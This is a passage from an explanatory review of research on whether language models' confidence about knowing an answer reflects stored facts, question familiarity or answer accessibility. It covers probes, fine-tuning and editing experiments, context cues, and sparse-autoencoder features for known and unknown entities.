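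The hint corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of errors, depending on the model. A random token in the same place made every model less accurate. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them, between 40 and 50 per cent, in all but the three weakest models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning 16 times without a hint, at least one attempt was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors.

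However, a first token gives away part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P might guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore ran a crossed-cue control on four models. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities, and tested each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They matched the two tokens on the probability the model had assigned to each as the start of the answer, and used only questions for which the correct first token wasn't among the model's likely choices.

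The models followed both correct and incorrect hints. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74 per cent of questions after a correct start and 78 per cent after an incorrect one. But on 60 to 67 per cent of questions, against 50 per cent by chance, the four models were more certain about how to continue the correct start than the incorrect one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this difference remained when answer types were matched more finely. A stored link between the question and the answer would explain the difference, because the model would then have a stored answer to complete.

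The preference is modest, and the models could make little use of it. The researchers knew the right answer and supplied its beginning. When they instead had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it produced at least one correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but it was usually more certain about its own wrong start. Choosing answers by certainty helped only about as much as beam search, a standard method that develops several possible answers at once. Sok and colleagues say the models "recognize" correct starts, but they calculated certainty from token probabilities and didn't ask the models for a judgment.

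Even if a language model did base its confidence on this certainty, the stored fact would affect the judgment only by making one continuation easier to complete than another. This is the indirect route in Koriat's model, S → P → J, so the language model wouldn't be detecting the memory without retrieval.

### Can a model look back at a conversation?

The fourth candidate is different because the model can access the record as it works. Attention lets each new token draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. If someone asks a model whether it used the word "hammer" earlier, it can match the word in the question with the earlier one and use information about whose turn it appeared in. The architecture clearly permits this, and it is closer to consulting notes than to searching one's memory. But attention returns a weighted mixture of earlier hidden states, so the model can miss the right passage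 or confuse it with another.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could tell their own words from the user's. In some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others it received one word and made up the second. It then had to say where the second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

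In the first experiment, this question came immediately after each pair. The models identified their own words every time, and across all trials they were more confident when they were right about a word's source. In the second experiment, they completed 10 or 20 pairs before the test began. They correctly identified 66 per cent of the user's words but only 48 per cent of their own. Once the researchers allowed for differences between models and conditions, being right no longer reliably predicted confidence. Within a conversation, average confidence in right and wrong judgments differed by 0.001 of a point.

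That average combines two small, opposite effects. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 of a point higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones. When the models were told after each judgment whether it was right, confidence was 0.06 of a point lower for correct judgments. Without feedback, most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, which makes the lack of a relationship between confidence and accuracy less surprising. If their judgments were close to guesses, the correct ones were right largely by chance, which confidence would not predict.

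Llama 3.3 70B provides a better test because it could distinguish the sources well. With feedback and 10 pairs, its AUROC for confidence was 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among the user's words alone, it tended to be more confident when it was right.

The earlier words may not always have been available to the models. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the software's default, and a conversation that exceeded it could have lost its earliest turns. If the words were still in the context, the models had a readable record and often failed to use it. If some were gone, part of the result reflects missing text rather than poor monitoring. Repeating the experiment with a context long enough for the whole conversation would show whether missing text contributed.

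## Which experiments separate a familiar question from an accessible answer in a model?

A language model's claim that it can answer a question might depend on whether it can retrieve the answer, or only on how often its training text mentioned the subject. A model trained on a lot of text about Mozart can usually answer questions about him, so a test has to include questions about familiar subjects that the model can't answer, or about unfamiliar subjects that it can.

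### A two-by-two design

| | Answer accessible | Answer inaccessible |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | In which city was Mozart born? | Who was Mozart's tailor? |
| Unfamiliar subject | In which city was Johann Schenk born? | Who was Johann Schenk's tailor? |

Schenk was a minor composer of Mozart's time. Researchers would have to sort the questions separately for each model. They could estimate familiarity by counting how often a name appears in the training text, and accessibility by asking each question many times and counting the right answers. The theories predict these judgments:

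| Question | Detecting the stored answer | Familiarity | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's birthplace | High | High | High |
| Mozart's tailor | Low | High | Low, unless wrong names come readily |
| Schenk's birthplace | High | Low | High |
| Schenk's tailor | Low | Low | Low |

In the two middle rows, familiarity makes different predictions from the other theories. Detection and accessibility differ only in special cases. If the model readily produces a wrong name for Mozart's tailor, accessibility predicts a high judgment and detection a low one. If the model has stored an answer that it can't retrieve, detection predicts a high judgment and accessibility a low one. Models do have such answers. Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise the answers to some reversed questions in a multiple-choice test but couldn't produce them.

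Ordinary question sets contain few questions from the middle rows, so a model that judges only by familiarity can seem to know which answers it knows. Suppose such a model takes a test with 40 questions like Mozart's birthplace, 40 like Schenk's tailor and 10 of each of the other two kinds. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the model gives the right answer higher confidence in 1,600 of the 2,500 pairs and equal confidence in 800. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.80. With 25 questions of each kind, the same model would score 0.50.

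No study of models has yet filled all four cells with matched questions, but four controls do part of the work:

1. Predict correctness from the question alone. If a program that has only the text of the questions predicts a model's errors as well as the model does, the model's judgments needn't reflect anything about its own memory.
2. Ask a different model to predict the first model's errors. A capable second model can also take into account how famous the subject is, which a simple text classifier may miss. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues made a similar comparison when they set people's own feelings of knowing against group averages.
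3. Change the weights and keep the question. If a model learns who Mozart's tailor was, the wording of the question is the same as before but the answer is now accessible. However, training on the question itself also makes it more familiar.
4. Change the context and keep the weights. Text placed before a question can make its subject more familiar without teaching the model anything permanent, but it can also help the model answer.

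A model that beats the first two controls may still be relying on cues, such as its familiarity with a name. That familiarity is information about that particular model, just as the letters that come to a person's mind are private to that person.

### How much does the question alone predict?

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question predicts a model's errors. They began with shortcuts in common data sets. In Mintaka, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions but only 40 per cent of those with numerical answers, so a probe can predict correctness partly from the form of the question. Some data sets also list too few right answers. One gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to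 questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong.

Their measure is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They ran each question through sBERT, a small model with 22.7 million weights that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict from this vector whether Llama would answer correctly. sBERT should register the topic and form of a question but contain few facts, and it has no information about Llama. In symbols,

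AQE = A(φ′(s′))

model-side contribution ≈ A(φ(s)) − AQE

Here s is Llama's hidden state just before it answers, s′ is the vector from sBERT, φ and φ′ are separately trained classifiers, and A is a measure of their performance, such as AUROC.

Seo and colleagues also made harder versions of the data sets by removing certain types of question or testing the classifiers on topics that weren't in their training data. The results for Llama 3 8B, as AUROC, were:

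| Data set | Question alone (AQE) | Llama's hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions, new topics | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
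| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The paper also gives 0.68 for HotpotQA's AQE, which is the figure for another data set, HaluEval. For Mintaka it prints a difference of 0.085, which doesn't match its own scores. On a sixth set, SimpleQuestions, AQE was also 0.68.

An AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel is hard to interpret as evidence of self-knowledge on its own, because a program with no information about Llama scored 0.83. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the two scores were 0.90 and 0.86.

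The subtraction assumes that the contributions of the question and the model add up:

A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q)) + A(φ(s_M))

where s_Q and s_M are the question-side and model-side information in the hidden state. AUROC doesn't behave like this. Two useless sources of information would each score 0.5, for a total of 1, which is a perfect score. The difference makes more sense as what the hidden state adds to the question than as a score for self-knowledge.

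Overlap between the sources is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a model knows everything about geography and nothing about opera. A perfect detector of stored answers and a program that recognises only the topic would both have an AUROC of 1, so the subtraction would attribute none of the detector's performance to stored answers. The subtraction can also overstate Llama's self-knowledge. sBERT may not capture that Mozart is more famous than Schenk, and an effect of fame would then be counted as self-knowledge.

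The differences are larger in most of the harder sets, and Seo and colleagues infer from this that classifiers use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. But a low AQE also leaves more room for improvement. The hidden state closed 35 per cent of the gap between AQE and a perfect score on ParaRel, and 30 per cent on the version with new topics. For HotpotQA the share rose slightly, from 35 to 40 per cent.

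A simpler signal than the hidden state performed better on new topics. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token. The average scored 0.73 on the new ParaRel topics and 0.76 on the new Mintaka topics, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for the hidden state. A single average can't contain much detail about a question's topic, so it offers fewer shortcuts. It depends on how strongly the model favours particular answers, which is closer to accessibility than to familiarity.

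### Changing the weights

Seo and colleagues studied classifiers, whereas Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied judgments that the model makes itself. They asked, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and computed

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities of the two replies. They then checked whether the model's most likely answer was right.

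They trained seven models on factual questions and answers and measured how this changed their judgments:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | AUROC of J |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 → 22 | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35 → 41 | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39 → 51 | 0.739 → 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 → 60 | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66 → 72 | 0.762 → 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 → 72 | 0.819 → 0.793 |
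| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 → 76 | 0.672 → 0.634 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly, but in six the judgments became less accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones. A monitor that detects whatever is stored should have detected the new facts too. Only the 3B model's fall was large, though, and the two smallest models were close to chance from the start. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least six falls in seven would happen about 6 per cent of the time. The errors also differed, with the 7B model more often labelling questions it got right as ones it couldn't answer, and the 32B model more often labelling questions it got wrong as ones it could.

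Training could also have disrupted the judgments more generally, for instance by making the models worse at yes-or-no questions. In a larger experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions cut accuracy on other trivia questions from 67 to 55 per cent. AUROC on those questions fell from 0.69 to 0.52, though three further runs with a larger batch size gave about 0.63.

A gentler training method gives better evidence because it taught the model the answers without reducing its accuracy on other questions. Fu and colleagues took the model's own sampled responses, replaced any wrong answer with the right one, and trained the model only on the words of the answer. Accuracy rose from 68 to 97 per cent on the training questions and stayed at about 68 per cent on the others. But the model's judgments got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.70 to 0.58 on the training questions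 and from 0.69 to 0.60 on the others.

#### Editing 200 facts

The researchers also edited 200 facts in a model using MEMIT, a method like ROME that changes many facts at once. Accuracy on these facts rose from 3.5 to 64 per cent, while AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. The fall itself means little, because the model got only about 7 of the 200 questions right before the edit, which gives the first AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.11.

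The score after the edit is more informative, because the model then got 128 questions right and 72 wrong. The AUROC of 0.553 is about one standard error above chance, so the model's judgments barely separated the edits that had worked from those that hadn't. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because the AUROC on other trivia questions was still 0.709. The near-chance score counts against detection of stored answers, but a more direct test would be whether the judgments rose on average once the answers became accessible, which AUROC can't show.

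#### Training the judgment to keep up

Training the judgments directly on examples of right and wrong answers repaired them, and all seven models ended with a higher AUROC than they started with. In another set of experiments, however, two Llama 2 models stayed at 0.50 even after this training.

Fu and colleagues then used a more elaborate method, training a separate set of weight changes to make the judgment, which they call the feeling-of-knowing channel. They saved several versions of the model while it was learning new facts, and trained the channel to predict which questions each version could answer. The correct reply to the same question might be "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.77, and to 0.81 after a further stage that rewarded the model for answering when it could and explaining itself when it couldn't. An existing method, EliCal,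 also reached 0.81 on the original model, so the new method's advantage is that it copes better with updates to the model.

The channel needed retraining as the model learned more facts, which shouldn't be necessary if it were detecting stored answers. Over three rounds of new facts, the score of a channel frozen after the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754, while that of a channel retrained each round stayed near 0.80. After the third round, the frozen channel said "yes" to 75 per cent of the questions that the model got wrong, up from 46 per cent. The signs of knowing that it had learned were still useful but had become less reliable.

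Fu and colleagues also applied causal tracing to the yes-or-no judgment in the original models. In Qwen models of all sizes, restoring a hidden state had the most effect about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research on other models had traced factual recall to about one-third. They take this difference as a sign that the judgment is separate from recall. But a model must settle on "yes" or "no" late in the network whatever the question, so tracing an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same subject would be a useful comparison. In the 14B model, the late effect appeared whether the judgment was right or wrong.

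#### Teaching a model fictional facts

Researchers can use invented facts to test the case in which a question's subject is unfamiliar but its answer is accessible. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* to test whether their training method teaches models to do more than recognise familiar questions.

The method, called ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy answers a question and, in a separate conversation, replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns two points for a right answer and a "yes", one point for a "no" whether its answer is right or wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer and a "yes". ESMA then moves the original model's weights towards those of the better-scoring copies.

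Park and colleagues score the judgments with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The hit rate is the proportion of "yes" replies among questions that the model answers correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion among those it gets wrong. A model with rates of 70 and 35 per cent would score 0.52 + 0.39 = 0.91, while one that says "yes" equally often in both cases would score zero. Training on trivia questions raised d′ from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02 in five models. It also improved judgments on three other sets of questions.

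These measures correct for a general tendency to say "yes", but they don't exclude judgments based on the question. A model could learn from trivia questions that the ones about famous people are easier, and this would help with other question sets too.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events, which raised its accuracy from 1 to 52 per cent. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia, and d′ for the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model's judgments reflect its newly acquired knowledge "independent of the cue-familiarity heuristic".

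The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The invented subjects were unfamiliar to the model before training, but it then trained on the questions themselves. Its accuracy of about half would be expected if the test included both halves of the set and the model had learned the half it trained on. In that case, the questions it could answer would be the same ones it had seen in training, and familiarity alone would distinguish them from the rest.

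The other figures raise a further doubt. After ESMA, the model's "yes" or "no" matched whether its answer was right on 48.97 per cent of the fictional questions. It answered 51.09 per cent correctly, so saying "no" every time would have matched on 48.91 per cent. If all these figures describe the same replies, the model said "no" to almost every question, and the d′ of 0.65 depends on roughly one "yes" per thousand questions. A familiarity account predicts that the model would deny knowing answers it had learned about unfamiliar subjects, but a general shift towards "no" would produce the same result.

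A better version would make the two halves equally familiar by training the model on every question but giving it the answers to only half. Schunn and colleagues similarly showed people arithmetic problems without letting them answer. If the model then claimed to know only the answers it had learned, familiarity with the questions couldn't be the reason.

### Changing the context

Fu and colleagues also tested which cues affect the judgments, this time using Qwen2.5 7B with its trained judgment channel. They put short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer:

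| Text before the question | Average J | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6 |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7 |

The misleading sentences are the closest equivalent to the experiment in which people became more confident in "Hickok" after reading the name. They raised the average judgment by 0.173, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. If the judgment depended only on whether the model could answer correctly, it shouldn't have risen.

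Related words are weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues report that judgments were 0.490 higher after related words than after unrelated ones, mostly because the unrelated words lowered judgments. Compared with no text, related words raised judgments by only 0.075. They also raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, so the higher judgments may have been justified.

Unrelated words produced the largest mismatch between judgment and accuracy. The average judgment dropped by 0.415 even though the model answered slightly more questions correctly. This is consistent with a judgment that depends on how coherent the whole prompt is. But the model may also have treated the words as material it was supposed to use, and replied "no" because they didn't contain the answer.

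The experiment can't show whether familiarity or accessibility raised the judgments, because a misleading sentence about Mozart's tailor makes the subject more familiar and may also suggest a name. Incorrect sentences raised judgments more than correct ones did, perhaps because the researchers allowed incorrect sentences to include a wrong answer but excluded correct sentences that contained the right one. If so, accessibility explains the difference better than familiarity does. Testing sentences that mention the subject without suggesting any answer would help separate the two.

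#### When every answer is wrong

Another test looked for the effect of wrong answers that come readily. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. They then calculated how often the model had given its most frequent wrong answer:

| Samples with the same wrong answer | Average J | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
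| Up to 20% | 0.41 | 840 |
| 20–40% | 0.49 | 178 |
| 40–60% | 0.57 | 71 |
| 60–80% | 0.59 | 29 |
| Over 80% | 0.81 | 31 |

Judgments rose with consistency even though the model never produced a right answer. This resembles Koriat's result with deceptive questions, which made people confident by bringing a wrong answer to mind. The correlation was modest (0.24), and the highest group had only 31 questions.

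This evidence is also only correlational. Questions with consistent answers may have more familiar subjects, or a form that allows few possible answers. A model might also be detecting a false "fact" it has stored, like people who firmly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital. The misleading sentences are better evidence on this point because the researchers added them to the same questions without changing the weights.

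#### Revealing the model's reasoning

The last test used 440 mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution to each, and the researchers then asked it whether it could solve the problem, showing it more and more of its solution. AUROC was 0.60 with only the problem, 0.67 with half the solution and 0.91 with all of it. The gap between the average judgments for correct and incorrect solutions grew from 0.05 to 0.32.

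The result fits an account in which people and models base judgments on whatever a search has produced so far. But with the full solution available, the model is judging whether its written answer is right, which is closer to a retrospective confidence judgment than to a judgment of whether it could answer. Working through a mathematics problem also differs from retrieving a fact, and mistakes in the working could reveal that an answer is wrong.

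Fu and colleagues ran all three tests on the trained channel and didn't repeat them with the original model, so they can't tell whether training created the sensitivity to these cues or the original model already had it. Training on correctness would plausibly teach a model to report higher confidence when it has related context or its answers are consistent, since both usually accompany success. The results show that cues can still mislead a judgment trained to be accurate, which matters for the claim that accuracy is evidence of direct access. They provide less evidence about the judgments of models without such training.

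### Repetition and fluency

No published study seems to have replicated Reder's experiments, or Schwartz and Metcalfe's, in language models and measured the model's feeling of knowing. Researchers have borrowed other designs from memory research. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, tested recognition rather than judgments of knowing, by having models study lists of facts or words and then say which ones they had studied.

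The closest experiments concern the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before. Psychologists usually explain the effect by fluency, meaning that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth. According to *CogBias* (2026), a meta-analysis of 61 studies in people found a medium effect (0.50 standard deviations).

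*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models with simulated social media feeds. Each model received five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, for truth or for another quality such as importance or interest. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points in Gemma 3 4B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B. It had no detectable effect in GPT-5-nano.

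Gemma was the only model in which repetition clearly raised every rating and raised truth the most. In Qwen, repetition raised importance more than truth, so the model may have rated repeated statements higher in general. In Llama, repetition raised truth slightly and lowered the other ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues know of only one earlier direct test, from 2023, in which an older OpenAI model rated repeated statements as truer but not as more interesting or important. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and rating a statement as true is different from claiming to know an answer.

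These experiments may not have changed fluency. The earlier posts were still in the context, so the models could use the repetition as evidence, whereas people in these studies usually have to rely on memory. Fluency also means something different in a model. People process familiar words faster, but a standard language model puts every token through the same number of layers. A possible counterpart is the probability the model assigns to the words of the question. Researchers could test this by writing a more predictable and a less predictable version of each question, keeping only the pairs that the model answers equally well, and checking whether its judgments change.

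## What signals of familiarity exist inside models, and do they decide whether a model answers?

If familiarity affects whether a model answers a question, the model's hidden states should contain a signal of familiarity. Researchers have found signals that distinguish names a model has facts about from obscure or invented ones. They have also strengthened, weakened and removed these signals to see whether the model then answers.

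### Features for known and unknown names

The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into simpler parts. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning of its own. The autoencoder therefore approximates the whole hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Researchers call each direction dⱼ a feature. Its activation aⱼ measures how strongly it is present at a given token, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate approximations and for using many features at once, so nearly all activations are zero at any one token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it, so a label such as "known name" is an interpretation.

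Suppose a basketball feature has the direction (1, 0), a known-name feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The hidden state (2.6, 0.8) is then 2 times the basketball direction plus 1 times the known-name direction. To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden state. Adding 3 times the known-name direction gives (4.4, 3.2), which raises that feature from 1 to 4 and leaves the basketball feature at 2.

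Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two models from Google. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each feature then received a score:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

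They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types, which ruled out features that worked for only one type, such as films. They chose an unknown-entity feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-entity feature.

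The features also worked, though less reliably, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53 to 76 per cent of the titles, and the known-entity feature was active for 6 to 22 per cent. Some new songs may share a title with an old one.

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between these features' activations and the probability the model had given to the current token. The highest correlation was 0.067, for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that the features register more than how predictable a name is ("Jordan" is easier to guess after "Michael" than "Batkin" is), so they are probably not just a measure of fluency.

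That low correlation is weak evidence against predictability as the explanation, because the feature was active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens, and a feature that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with much. If we treat the feature as either on or off, the correlation is D√(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of tokens that activate it and D is the difference in average predictability between those tokens and the rest, in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.067 then means a difference of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large. The unknown-entity feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability is a less likely explanation for that feature. Comparing known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a better test.

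### Does changing the features change whether the model answers?

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base models, which only continue text, and then tested them in the chat versions, which Google had also trained to decline some questions. When they raised the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often than usual. In one example, the model normally declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when they raised the known-entity feature.

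These interventions were large, adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Their effect didn't grow steadily with strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B normally replied "Berlin, Germany". With the unknown-entity feature raised by 400 units, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and above 1,000 its replies started to break down.

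Removing a feature is better evidence because it keeps the model closer to its normal states. Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the network could write in the unknown-entity direction, and Gemma 2 2B then declined to answer far less often. Changing the features had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity feature affected how often the model declined, but raising the known-entity feature did not make it decline less.

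The features also affect retrieval. Some attention heads move facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer. In Gemma 2 2B, raising the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was famous, and raising the known-entity feature made them attend more. Steering may therefore change what the model can recall as well as its willingness to answer, so it doesn't isolate a judgment of knowing.

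In a more direct test, the model was asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and the same question about other names. Raising the unknown-entity feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and raising the known-entity feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. But the unaltered model already tended to answer "yes" for unknown names. The features therefore have some influence on what the model says it knows, though the question was about knowing a person rather than knowing an answer.

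### Declining by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next word.

When Claude was only continuing text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. According to the researchers, three things determine which response it gives:

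1. Features that respond to the format of a conversation activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.

On this account, Claude declines unless something familiar stops it, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks an answer. When the researchers raised the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

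The same arrangement can produce errors. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It had also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher whose name didn't activate the known-answer features.

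A "known answer" feature can therefore be active when the model gives a wrong answer, as expected if the feature responds to the name. But Karpathy has written many papers, and one wrong title doesn't show that Claude had stored none of them. A cleaner test would be to ask a question about a famous person when Claude had never seen the answer.

The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Raising the unknown-name features didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The researchers' evidence comes from a few prompts and, like Ferrando and colleagues', from models released in 2024. Other mechanisms may determine when later models decline.

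### How similar is this to familiarity in people?

The signals in these models resemble cue familiarity in several respects, but the experiment that established cue familiarity in people has no counterpart here:

| Cue familiarity in people | Closest evidence from models |
|---|---|
| People sense familiarity quickly, before they retrieve an answer | The features appear in middle layers at the end of the name, before upper layers extract the answer |
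| A familiar question encourages people to search their memory | Raising the known-entity feature made attention heads draw more on the name |
| People claim to know answers they never learned if the question is familiar | Known-answer features were active when Claude named the wrong paper for Karpathy |
| Exposure to the question's words strengthens the feeling of knowing without improving recall | Untested, because neither study varied exposure to a name separately from knowledge about it |

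The similarity in the second row is the most interesting because it matches the first stage of Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model. But in Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads automatically reduce their use of an unfamiliar name, and nothing suggests that the language model chooses to give up.

The last row matters most for the theory. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by what the models knew about them, so the features they found could track exposure to a name, the number of stored facts about it, or both. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by training a model on many sentences that mention an invented person but reveal nothing about them. If the known-entity feature became active and the model started to invent answers, that would closely match Reder's results with familiar questions.

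### Does the signal concern a subject or a particular fact?

A signal about a name can't tell the model which facts about that person it has stored. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, measured how much a signal of this kind can predict. Their probe, called KEEN, uses the hidden state at the end of a name in a prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon". It averages this hidden state over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network, and computes

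predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where z is the averaged hidden state, θ is a set of learned coefficients, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained KEEN to predict the proportion of questions about each subject that the model would answer correctly. They had about five questions for each of 3,472 subjects.

On new subjects, KEEN's predictions correlated 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual proportions, depending on the model. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page correlated only 0.25 to 0.32. In two models, probes trained on these questions also predicted how accurate the model's biographies would be, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62. Models gave evasive answers more often about subjects with lower KEEN scores.

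The hidden state therefore contains more than a rough estimate of public fame. But page views are a poor measure of how often a name appeared in a model's training text, so KEEN may still be measuring exposure. KEEN also relies partly on the kind of subject. In a version based on which words the hidden state favours, "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy for Pythia 12B, which answered questions about politicians and sports teams well. Koriat judged his chances on the photography prize in much the same way.

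KEEN also can't predict which questions about a subject the model will get right, because the probe never receives the question. Gottesman and Geva point out that it might predict that a model will answer 55 per cent of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not that the model can't name his military academy. It gives every fact about Napoleon the same score, so its AUROC among questions about him would be exactly 0.5.

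Gottesman and Geva further trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 on average, and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. This result is harder to explain by familiarity alone, but the paragraphs added both exposure and facts, so it doesn't show which one KEEN detected. Accuracy on other subjects fell, while their KEEN scores hardly changed.

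To find out why, the researchers took 85 subjects for which the model's average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 but KEEN scores had not fallen. They copied the hidden states for each subject from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model had kept the information but could no longer retrieve it normally, so for these subjects KEEN tracked availability better than accessibility.

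This result comes close to Hart's monitor, but KEEN measures how much the model knows about a subject, not whether it has stored a particular answer. KEEN is also the researchers' instrument rather than part of the model, and they didn't test whether the model itself still claimed to know these subjects.

A signal that appears after the whole question could be more specific. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, at the tokens that follow a user's question. They excluded questions that the model declined to answer. One feature distinguished questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active in passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

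This feature could reflect whether the model can retrieve the particular fact. It might also respond to the kind of fact the question asks for, since a model is more likely to know which country a city is in than its elevation. A question-only control like the one Seo and colleagues used would show how much this feature adds.

### Errors that come from real associations

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it draws on something the model has learned about Obama, who lived and worked in Chicago for years. If the model's internal signals reflect only whether it has recalled something about Obama, they will look much the same as when it answers correctly.

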